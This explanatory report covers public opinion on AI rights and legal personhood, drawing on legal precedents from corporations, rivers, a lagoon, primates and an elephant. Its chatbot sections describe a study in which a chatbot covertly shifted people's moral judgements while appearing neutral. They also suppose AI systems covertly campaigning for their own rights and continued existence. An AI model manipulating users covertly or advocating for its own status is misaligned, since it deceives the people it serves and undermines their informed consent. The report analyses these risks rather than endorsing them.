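Americans in the robot survey tended to be the most willing to grant rights and Europeans the least, although the European Parliament had proposed electronic persons. The researchers warn against a cultural explanation, and a sample of 97 online workers is far too small to represent the European Union.

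### How a conjoint experiment works

Corion varied in only two ways. Real AI systems differ in many more, including their looks, their jobs and how they treat people. Researchers can study many features at once with a conjoint experiment, a method that marketing departments use to find out which product features attract buyers. Participants choose between two descriptions shown side by side, then do the same with other pairs. A computer sets the features at random each time.

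In an invented example with two features, each AI either cooperates with humans or does not, and has either a human-like body or no body. People see many random pairs of these AIs and say which one in each pair it would be worse to harm.

| Invented AI | How often people chose it as the worse one to harm |
|---|---|
| Cooperates, has a body | 70% |
| Cooperates, has no body | 54% |
| Does not cooperate, has a body | 46% |
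| Does not cooperate, has no body | 30% |

To find the effect of cooperation, the researchers average the two AIs that cooperate and subtract the average of the two that do not:

(70% + 54%) ÷ 2 − (46% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 24 percentage points

The body cannot distort this result, because half of the AIs in each group have one. The difference for the body, calculated the same way by comparing the first and third rows with the second and fourth, is 16 points.

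The real experiment, reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), used 11 features. Each of the 1,163 American participants was shown 13 pairs of artificial beings, described by seven of the features, and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The table shows the effects of most of the features.

| Feature of the AI | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
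|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements (to a great extent, not at all) | +24 |
| Expresses emotions (same comparison) | +22 |
| Recognises emotions in others (same comparison) | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans (same comparison) | +18 |
| Has a human-like body (instead of none) | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage (to a great extent, not at all) | +12 |
| Communicates in human language (same comparison) | +11 |
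| Acts without human control (same comparison) | +11 |
| Works for a business (instead of being a social companion) | −10 |

Expressing emotion could suggest to participants that an AI has feelings. But acting morally and cooperating concern how it treats others, and they mattered more than speaking fluently or trying to avoid damage. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and so extend moral concern to it only if it shows good intentions. Their experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a long record of good behaviour might reassure the public much as an off-switch would, and one widely reported betrayal could badly damage support for AI rights.

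Public sympathy may not lead to company-like status for AI. Participants showed more concern for an AI whose purpose was companionship than for a business agent, but legislators are most likely to consider that status for AI that trades, keeps accounts or manages property.

An important limit of the method is that participants had to choose one of the two AIs, even if they thought harming a machine was never wrong. The percentages therefore rank AIs against each other but do not show whether participants would grant anything to even the most appealing one. The question was also about harm, which people can oppose without favouring legal rights, as they did with cruelty to robots.

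### A month of conversation

These participants all read about imaginary machines. Since then, millions of people have had long conversations with real ones, and researchers have begun to study how repeated contact affects people's views.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

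Belief that AI is conscious rose by about five points with repeated use over a month, but did not change significantly after a single conversation. The effect is small, but it comes from real conversations and suggests that experiments lasting a few minutes may miss some effects of contact with AI. The comparison between a month and a single conversation is slightly less reliable than the comparison between versions of the model, because the two groups took part in separate trials.

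In the first conversation, participants found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was four points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and this gap grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to wanting something more while liking it less.

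This pattern makes it hard to predict how contact with chatbots will affect support for AI rights. Growing attachment might make people want to protect a chatbot from deletion, but users who are tiring of its company may not campaign for it. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off somewhat. A company that wanted customers to care about its chatbot would therefore have reason to make it only moderately warm.

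Attachment to one chatbot may also affect how people see other chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave a new general-purpose chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. They had all chosen to befriend an AI, so the result is weak evidence about people who avoid chatbots, but it suggests that a user's sympathy can extend beyond a single product. Neither this study nor the British trial was about legal rights.

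### Chatbots that argue

Companions may change people's minds as a side effect, but a chatbot can also be instructed to change them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral an event was, from 1 to 9, and discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The chatbot had instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down while appearing neutral, mostly by asking questions, for example about harm that somebody could have foreseen. The paper reports lasting changes.

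This kind of experiment needs a comparison group because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This chatbot was also pushing people toward milder ratings, so its effect is how much more their ratings changed than those of people who had a conversation without the persuasion.

The events raised ordinary moral questions, so the result may not carry over to AI rights. People might be suspicious of a chatbot that argued for its own rights, because it would have an obvious interest in the outcome. If it hid its purpose, as this one did, it would avoid the suspicion but create a worse problem. If a majority voted for AI personhood after months of covert persuasion by the systems that would benefit, opponents could reasonably say that the public had not consented.

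This lends some support to Hoel and Aguirre's worry that AI systems will plead for themselves tirelessly. But a developer that did not want its products to gain rights could also have them ask users a few gentle questions about accountability.

### From a survey answer to a vote

Specialists do not seem to expect public opinion to change dramatically. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median guess was that 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own, ten years after the first one existed. Respondents also guessed that half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm and 30% would favour civil rights beyond that.

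When a pollster asks Americans to assume that an AI has experiences, their answers are already similar to the experts' forecasts, with 48% supporting legal protection and 36% supporting some civil and political rights. The questions are not identical, and the experts disagreed widely, so the match may be partly luck. But if the forecasts are about right, the number of people who believe that AIs have experiences will change, while the share who would support protection or rights on that assumption will stay about the same. The median forecast is also that twice as many people will believe in digital minds as will want to give them civil rights.

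Even accurate polling would not tell us which side would win a referendum. Ladak and colleagues point out that people do not always act the way they choose in hypothetical cases. Their example is privacy, which people consistently say they value but give away online.

A vote differs from that case because an individual voter gives up almost nothing by ticking "yes". In that respect a ballot paper is quite like a questionnaire. The main difference is the campaign, during which voters hear from opponents, learn what the bill would cost, and find out whether politicians they trust support it. Undecided people also have to choose a side or stay at home.

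Legal protection for an AI that can feel, one of the more popular ideas in the polls, shows how much this could matter. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 48% were in favour, 28% were opposed and 24% were undecided. The next table gives hypothetical results, assuming that everybody votes.

| What happens during the campaign | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided voters split evenly | 60% | 40% |
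| Undecided voters break two to one against | 56% | 44% |
| The same, and one supporter in six changes sides | 47% | 53% |

Roughly one in six opponents switched after reading one of Lima and colleagues' messages for a minute or two. Some may have switched because they answered the questions twice, and in a real campaign, messages from the two sides would partly cancel out. But if short, favourable messages can move that many opponents, short, hostile ones can presumably move as many supporters, so a 20-point lead in a poll would not be safe.

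Company-like status for AI starts with less public support, since Lima and colleagues' participants firmly opposed letting AI own assets or sign contracts. Their opposition softened most when they learned that companies already do these things. Opponents' most effective argument might be that nobody would be able to turn the machines off, even if the bill contained no such provision. The result of a referendum would therefore depend partly on which description voters had in mind, and whoever drafted the question would have considerable influence over the result.

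## Whether legislatures wait for the public: companies, rivers and animals

Companies became legal persons without a referendum, and so did the Whanganui River, which was given that status by New Zealand's Parliament. When the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt held a vote on rights for primates, three-quarters of voters rejected them. The non-human persons that legislatures have created mostly had organised supporters and few determined opponents, whereas AI personhood currently has determined opponents and few organised supporters. These precedents are therefore weak grounds for a government that favours AI personhood to legislate without asking the public.

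| Case | Who asked | Who decided | Public view | What the law granted | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General incorporation, New York, 1811–1846 | Manufacturers and critics of political favouritism | Legislature, then voters | Hostile to special charters | Company status for anyone who met the conditions | Yes |
| *Citizens United*, 2010 | A conservative non-profit company | US Supreme Court, 5–4 | About 80% opposed | Unlimited spending on election advertising | Yes |
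| Ecuador's constitution, 2008 | Environmental and Indigenous groups | Elected assembly, then voters | 64% approved the whole text | Rights for nature in general | Yes |
| Whanganui River, 2017 | Local Māori | Parliament | No public vote | Legal personhood, with two guardians | Yes |
| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain, 2022 | Professors and 639,826 signatories | Parliament | No public vote | Legal personhood, with three governing bodies | Yes, after a 7–5 court ruling |
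| Lake Erie, Toledo, 2019 | Local residents | City voters | 61% in favour, on very low turnout | Rights that any resident could enforce | No, a judge struck it down in 2020 |
| Primates, Basel-Stadt, 2022 | An animal-rights group | Voters | 75% against | Nothing | – |
| Happy the elephant, 2022 | An animal-rights group | New York's highest court, 5–2 | No public vote | Nothing | – |

### How companies outgrew their charters

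Until the nineteenth century, people who wanted to form a company usually needed their own charter, from the monarch or Parliament in Britain and from the state legislature in America. Ehrett notes that Britain had earlier reserved full corporate personhood for governmental and church bodies. A charter specified the company's purpose and often limited its capital and lifespan. Legislators decided each application separately, which favoured people with connections, and many Americans came to see charters as a corrupt privilege.

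In 1811 New York let manufacturers in certain industries form a company by filing a certificate. These companies could have no more than $100,000 in capital and expired after 20 years. In 1846 the state's voters approved, by more than two to one, a new constitution that banned special charters for most purposes and made general incorporation laws the normal way to form a company. Britain introduced incorporation by registration in 1844, when most adults could not vote, and added limited liability in 1855.

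There were no opinion polls at the time, so it is hard to say whether Americans approved of companies as such. Many resented unequal access to incorporation, and general incorporation laws addressed this by offering everyone the same terms. AI personhood has no comparable appeal, because no AI system has a legal status that others lack.

American companies got their constitutional rights from judges. The Fourteenth Amendment was meant mainly to protect people freed from slavery, but before the hearing in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, the chief justice announced that its guarantee of equal protection covered corporations. The Court's opinion did not decide the point, but the Court's official reporter put the remark in a summary of the case, and later judges treated it as settled law.

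The public paid much more attention in 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. The ruling let companies and unions spend unlimited amounts of their own money on election advertising, provided they acted independently of candidates. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll the following month, 80% of Americans opposed the ruling, including 76% of Republicans. In 2012, about three-quarters of Montana's voters approved an initiative declaring that corporations have no constitutional rights because they are not human beings. Two years later, 54 US senators voted to advance a constitutional amendment on campaign spending, six short of the 60 needed to proceed.

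How strongly people objected depended partly on the question they were asked. In a Gallup survey a few months before the *Citizens United* ruling, 55% said the law should treat donations from companies and unions the same way as donations from individuals. Even so, few court decisions have been so unpopular for so long, and the ruling still stands.

A right can therefore survive without the public's consent if it rests on a constitution that is hard to amend. If the Supreme Court held that an AI system had a right to free speech, the exclusion laws in Idaho and Tennessee could not override that right. Ehrett thinks the simplest way to reach something like AI personhood is for courts to treat a chatbot's output as the speech of the company behind it. The company would hold the right, without voters or legislators having agreed to anything new.

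### Nature with people behind it

Ecuador was the first country to put rights of nature in its constitution. An elected assembly drafted the text, and 64% of voters approved it in September 2008. The constitution gives nature a right to exist and to be restored after damage, and any person or community can demand that the authorities enforce those rights. But voters had a single yes-or-no choice on 444 articles, only four of which set out the rights of nature. The president's popularity and the promises of social spending probably mattered more to most of them, so the 64% is weak evidence of public support for the rights of nature.

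The rights have nevertheless outlasted the government that introduced them. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in a protected cloud forest, Los Cedros. In November 2025 about six in ten voters rejected a proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, which might have removed the rights.

New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in a 2017 act that settled a grievance Māori along the river had petitioned Parliament about since the 1870s and taken to court in 1938. The act also transferred the state's share of the riverbed to the river. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in it. The state paid NZ$80 million in compensation and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health. Existing private property rights did not change.

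New Zealand held no referendum on the settlement, and most New Zealanders had little reason to want one, because it cost a modest amount of public money and took away nothing they owned. The idea has since become less controversial, and in January 2025 Parliament voted unanimously to give legal personhood to a mountain, Taranaki Maunga.

The campaign for the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon in south-east Spain, involved the public much more directly. The preamble to the law, *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre, para el reconocimiento de personalidad jurídica* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022), mentions a demonstration of more than 55,000 people in 2019. University professors started a citizens' initiative, according to the Spanish Senate's *Diario de Sesiones* (2022). Spain's parliament has to consider such an initiative if it has 500,000 signatures, and La Marea's *El Mar Menor ya tiene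 firmas de sobra* reported that this one had 639,826, equal to between 1% and 2% of the Spanish population.

The lower house voted 274 to 53 in April 2022 to take up the bill. Of the 53 opponents, 52 belonged to the far-right party Vox, which spoke of a Soviet state "where the fish can vote" (Murcia Today, 2022). The Senate passed the bill that September with 230 votes in favour, three against and 30 abstentions (Williamson, *The Mar Menor becomes first European ecosystem with legal status*).

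The law gives the lagoon and its basin rights to exist, to evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. A committee of 13 represents the lagoon, with three members from the national government, three from the region and seven from the public, who at first were the campaigners. A second body is made up of guardians from local councils, unions, farmers, fishers and other groups, and unpaid scientists advise both. Anyone can sue in the lagoon's name, and those who win recover their legal costs.

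Vox challenged the law in Spain's constitutional court, arguing that rights are inseparable from freedom, dignity, conscience, will and responsibility, and that only humans have dignity. The Tribunal Constitucional (2024) upheld the law, with five of its 12 judges dissenting. It held that the lagoon's legal personality differs in nature from human personality, and that protecting the environment people depend on strengthens human dignity. The court called personhood as suitable, or unsuitable, as other tools parliament might have chosen.

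The lagoon's legal personhood has lasted, but it is less clear how much it has achieved. The guardians' body was supposed to exist within three months of the law's publication in October 2022, but the decree regulating the lagoon's governing bodies came only in early 2025. *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* (Lozano Cutanda, 2025), an analysis for a law firm, finds that legal uncertainty persists. *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* (Plaza Martín, 2025) argues that the law has created new problems of its own.

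### A majority in Toledo

In August 2014, pollution in Lake Erie made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, unsafe to drink for nearly three days. WOSU's *Federal Judge Rules Lake Erie Bill Of Rights Unconstitutional* (2020) reports that this affected about 400,000 people. Residents collected more than 10,000 signatures for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, and voters passed it in February 2019 with 61% of the vote.

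Only 16,215 people voted, though, and just under 10,000 of them voted yes, fewer than had signed the petition. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the measure, put turnout at 9% in All for Ohio's *This is Not a Close Call*. At that turnout, roughly one registered voter in 18 voted yes.

A farm business that spread fertiliser near the lake sued the day after the vote, and the state of Ohio later joined the case. In *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), Judge Jack Zouhary of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck down the whole measure. He wrote that the lake's right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" was so vague that catching fish or pulling up weeds might have violated it. The measure also tried to override state law on a lake that borders four states and two countries. He thought the city could probably have passed a carefully drafted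 law against pollution, and cited an ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that restricted certain fertilisers.

Ohio's legislators acted before the judge ruled, adding a clause to the state's 2019 budget that bars anyone from suing on behalf of nature. Idaho's exclusion law was also partly a reaction to the rights-of-nature movement. A local victory for one kind of non-human person can therefore make it harder to create other kinds.

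A law on AI personhood could easily repeat Toledo's mistakes. If it granted a right to continued existence, it would be unclear whether a software update violates that right, or whether deleting one copy out of a thousand does. A single city or state that recognised AI persons would also be making rules for outsiders, as Toledo did.

### Primates on the ballot

Basel-Stadt's vote in February 2022 is probably the closest thing to a referendum on natural personhood for non-humans. The group Sentience Politics proposed adding a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity for all non-human primates to the canton's constitution. Swissinfo's *Voters decline to give limited rights to non-human primates* calls the vote a world first. The official result, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022), shows 12,895 votes in favour and 38,150 against, on a turnout of 51%.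 Support was 27% in the city of Basel and 16% in the suburb of Riehen.

The primate rights proposal would have had almost no practical effect. Switzerland's highest court had ruled that the new rights would bind mainly the canton and its municipalities, which kept no primates. The zoo and private laboratories would have been affected little, if at all. The official voters' booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), explained this, and the government used the lack of effect as an argument against the proposal, since rights that protected no actual primates seemed pointless. The cantonal parliament had opposed the proposal by 55 votes to 25.

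The government's other arguments resemble those in the debate about AI. It warned that the change would dilute human rights, blur the line between humans and animals, and signal opposition to keeping animals at all. The drug industry, a large employer in Basel, also campaigned against the change. The timing may have hurt too. On the same day, 79.1% of Swiss voters rejected a national ban on animal experiments, according to the database Swissvotes, and some voters may have treated the two proposals as one.

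Hardly anybody in Basel doubts that a chimpanzee can feel, yet only a quarter of voters supported adding two rights for primates to the constitution. Like the treatment of farm animals, this result suggests that believing AI can feel may not be enough for people to grant it rights. A vote on AI similar to Basel's could fail even if belief in AI sentience became as common as belief in animal sentience.

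Spain's Mar Menor law, which made a lagoon a legal person, faced the same objection about human dignity and survived it. The law gave the lagoon its own list of rights, whereas the Basel proposal put monkeys in the section of the constitution that guarantees fundamental rights to humans. Claiming natural personhood for AI would raise the same problem as in Basel, which a company-like status might avoid.

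### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, touched a mark above her eye that she could see only in a mirror, which researchers took as a sign of self-awareness. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York's courts to declare her a legal person and move her to a sanctuary. The group relied on habeas corpus, a procedure courts use to free people who are unlawfully imprisoned.

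In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, voted 5 to 2 to deny habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant. The majority held that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, so Happy's intelligence was irrelevant. It rejected the comparison with companies because they bear legal duties in exchange for their rights. It also noted that Happy would only move to another enclosure, whereas habeas corpus in New York requires a right to immediate release.

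In his dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson noted that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. The majority called this an "odious comparison". A similar comparison was the least persuasive message in Lima and colleagues' experiment. Wilson still wrote that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules".

The earlier chimpanzee cases were decided largely on the ability to bear duties, so an AI that could bear them might have qualified for personhood. The majority's main reason in Happy's case makes that argument much weaker. If liberty belongs to humans because they are human, an AI would fail however capable it became. An AI also needs somebody's computers to run on, so a lawyer who sought its release would usually be asking for a transfer to another host, much as Happy's lawyers did.

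The majority also feared an "enormous destabilizing impact" on farming, medical research and the ownership of pets. It expected a flood of petitions and saw no clear way to decide which species qualified. Judges could raise the same objections to AI personhood, and the objections would be stronger if millions of copies could each file a petition.

The court told people who wanted change to take their case to the legislature. New York's legislators had already passed many protections for animals without making any animal a legal person. Vets must report suspected cruelty, divorce courts may consider a pet's interests, and the state has banned most elephant acts. Colorado's highest court later ruled similarly about five elephants (Peltz, 2026, *Happy the Elephant recognized herself in a mirror*, Associated Press). Happy remained at the zoo until she died in May 2026.

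### Whether AI has what the successful cases had

Companies, the Whanganui River and the Mar Menor had four things in common: organised people who wanted them to have legal personhood, named humans to exercise it, a limited set of rights, and a burden on everyone else that was tolerable. Ecuador's rights of nature are broad and have no named guardian, so legal rights can last without all four conditions. Basel's proposal was narrow and would have placed little burden on others, but it was still rejected. With so few cases, we can use these conditions to check a bill, but not to predict how a vote will go.

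AI has potential supporters but hardly any organised ones. The 6% or 7% of American adults who would miss their AI conversations a lot are a much larger share of their country's population than the Spaniards who signed the petition for the lagoon. But the campaigners in Murcia lived beside the water, knew each other and could march through Cartagena together. They also wanted clean beaches and a fishing industry. Chatbot users are scattered, and they already get most of what they want from a chatbot as customers.

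Businesses could organise the campaign for AI personhood. Ehrett points out that rights for chimpanzees were a marginal cause, whereas rights for AI would have far more capital behind them. Companies gained their own rights with that kind of backing. The money would pay for lobbyists and skilled lawyers, but it would also make the campaign look self-interested, unlike those of the Māori of the Whanganui and the professors in Murcia.

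A law can easily provide a guardian for an AI-run company by requiring a registered human owner. Finding one is harder for an AI that people want to protect from its owner, because the developer, who knows the system best, also has the clearest conflict of interest. The Mar Menor offers a model. Campaigners, councils and scientists share its guardianship, and government appointees hold only six of the 13 seats on the committee that represents it. Similar guardians for an AI would need a right to inspect the system and a budget for experts.

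A legislature could limit the rights mostly through drafting, with Salib and Goldstein's short list as a starting point. Opponents may not trust the limits, because American companies also started with short lists of rights and judges added to them. A clause stating that AI systems have only the rights listed in the statute would help, though it could not bind a court interpreting the constitution.

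AI is least likely to meet the condition that legal personhood place little burden on others. The Whanganui settlement did not affect private property, and even the Mar Menor law, which could restrict farming, added to environmental rules that farmers already had to follow. An AI with its own bank account could take customers from a local accountant and leave an injured pedestrian with nobody solvent to sue. Insurance and developer liability would compensate the pedestrian but not the accountant. The accountant would lose the same business to an AI that was somebody's property, but might resent the AI more if it were a legal person.

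### Persons with nobody inside

Humans have made the decision to sue in every lawsuit filed on a river's behalf. In the Spanish case, the government's lawyer defended the lagoon's status by arguing that every legal person is a fiction that acts through bodies made up of human beings. The New York judges similarly described companies as legal constructs through which human beings act. Both courts could therefore accept non-human legal persons and still hold humans responsible for those persons' actions. That reasoning would not cover an AI that acted on its own, and it would be harder to apply to a company run entirely by AI.

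The difference affects politics as well as law. People who disliked the Mar Menor law could blame its supporters and vote against them. Unlike the lagoon, an AI person might have plans of its own, so voters who accepted its status would be agreeing to live with decisions that no human had made.

AI systems can also be copied on a scale that rivers and companies cannot. There is one Whanganui River, and Parliament considered it for years. Companies can set up subsidiaries, but each one has usually required paperwork and people to run it, while copying software requires neither. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that many AI agents could form a hive mind, which would turn rights that looked harmless for one system into political power for a group. No river law has needed a rule about copies, but a law on AI could cap the number of AI persons or treat all copies of a system as one, as Zucca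 proposes for liability.

Companies are the better precedent for an AI that trades, and rivers are the better precedent for an AI that people want to protect. Neither is much of a guide to an AI that fits both descriptions. A campaigner who cites the Whanganui River to show that legal persons can be harmless, and companies to show that they can sign contracts, is combining two kinds of personhood that were granted on different terms.

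### Asking before legislating

A legislature that wanted the public's consent could start with a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and advocates over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. Ireland has used these assemblies more than most countries. In 2017, 64% of an assembly's members voted to allow abortion without restricting the reasons for it, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. But in March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that came out of an assembly's work, by 68% and 74%. The government had changed the wording before the vote, and critics partly blamed the defeat on that change.

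In 2023, an Irish citizens' assembly on biodiversity recommended a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution, including rights for nature itself. The government did not call one in the following two years. Ordinary people who spend several weekends considering rights for non-humans may therefore take the idea more seriously than their politicians do.

No citizens' assembly appears to have reached a conclusion on legal personhood for AI. Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly chosen people on AI in 2024, but they discussed how Europe should develop and govern the technology. An assembly on personhood would need to consider company-like status and natural personhood separately, and hear from people who might lose from each. It could not replace a poll, because even a perfectly random group of 99 measures national opinion only to within about ten percentage points. But it would show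 what people think after hearing the objections, which no survey on AI rights has yet done well.

Expert commissions cost less and have said more about AI personhood. The European Commission's two expert groups advised against it. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised it as a radical option in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it. AI Frontiers proposes that a US federal body such as the National AI Advisory Committee study the question, along with state committees and universities.

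Experts can get a law changed even when there is little public pressure for it. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence that octopuses, crabs and their relatives can feel, and the British government then added these animals to its bill on animal sentience. The change was easy to accept, partly because the act requires ministers to consider animals' welfare but sets no new rules for fishing boats or restaurants. A commission that recommended bank accounts for AI would meet more resistance. Some voters would also distrust experts with ties to the AI industry, so the choice of members might affect public acceptance as much as the commission's findings.

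The third way is a small trial like the one AI Frontiers suggests. New York's 1811 law was somewhat similar, since it capped capital, covered only a few industries and set a 20-year limit. A modern version might allow 50 AI-run companies under a law that expired after five years. Each company would have a registered owner, compulsory insurance and a limit on its assets. The legislature should appoint their overseers before the first company opens, because the Mar Menor waited a long time for its guardians. It should also decide in advance what would count as failure, such as even one uncompensated victim.

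After five years, voters could judge companies they had dealt with instead of having to imagine them. But the participants would not be typical, since only willing customers and confident developers would join. A good record among 50 closely watched companies also might not hold for 50,000. Opponents would have reason to fear that a temporary law would become permanent once businesses depended on it.

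A trial of this kind suits only a status that the state can take back. When the trial ended, the legislature could dissolve the companies and return their assets to the owners. The legislature could not run a five-year trial of natural personhood the same way, because an AI that really was a natural person would still have a right to exist after the law expired.
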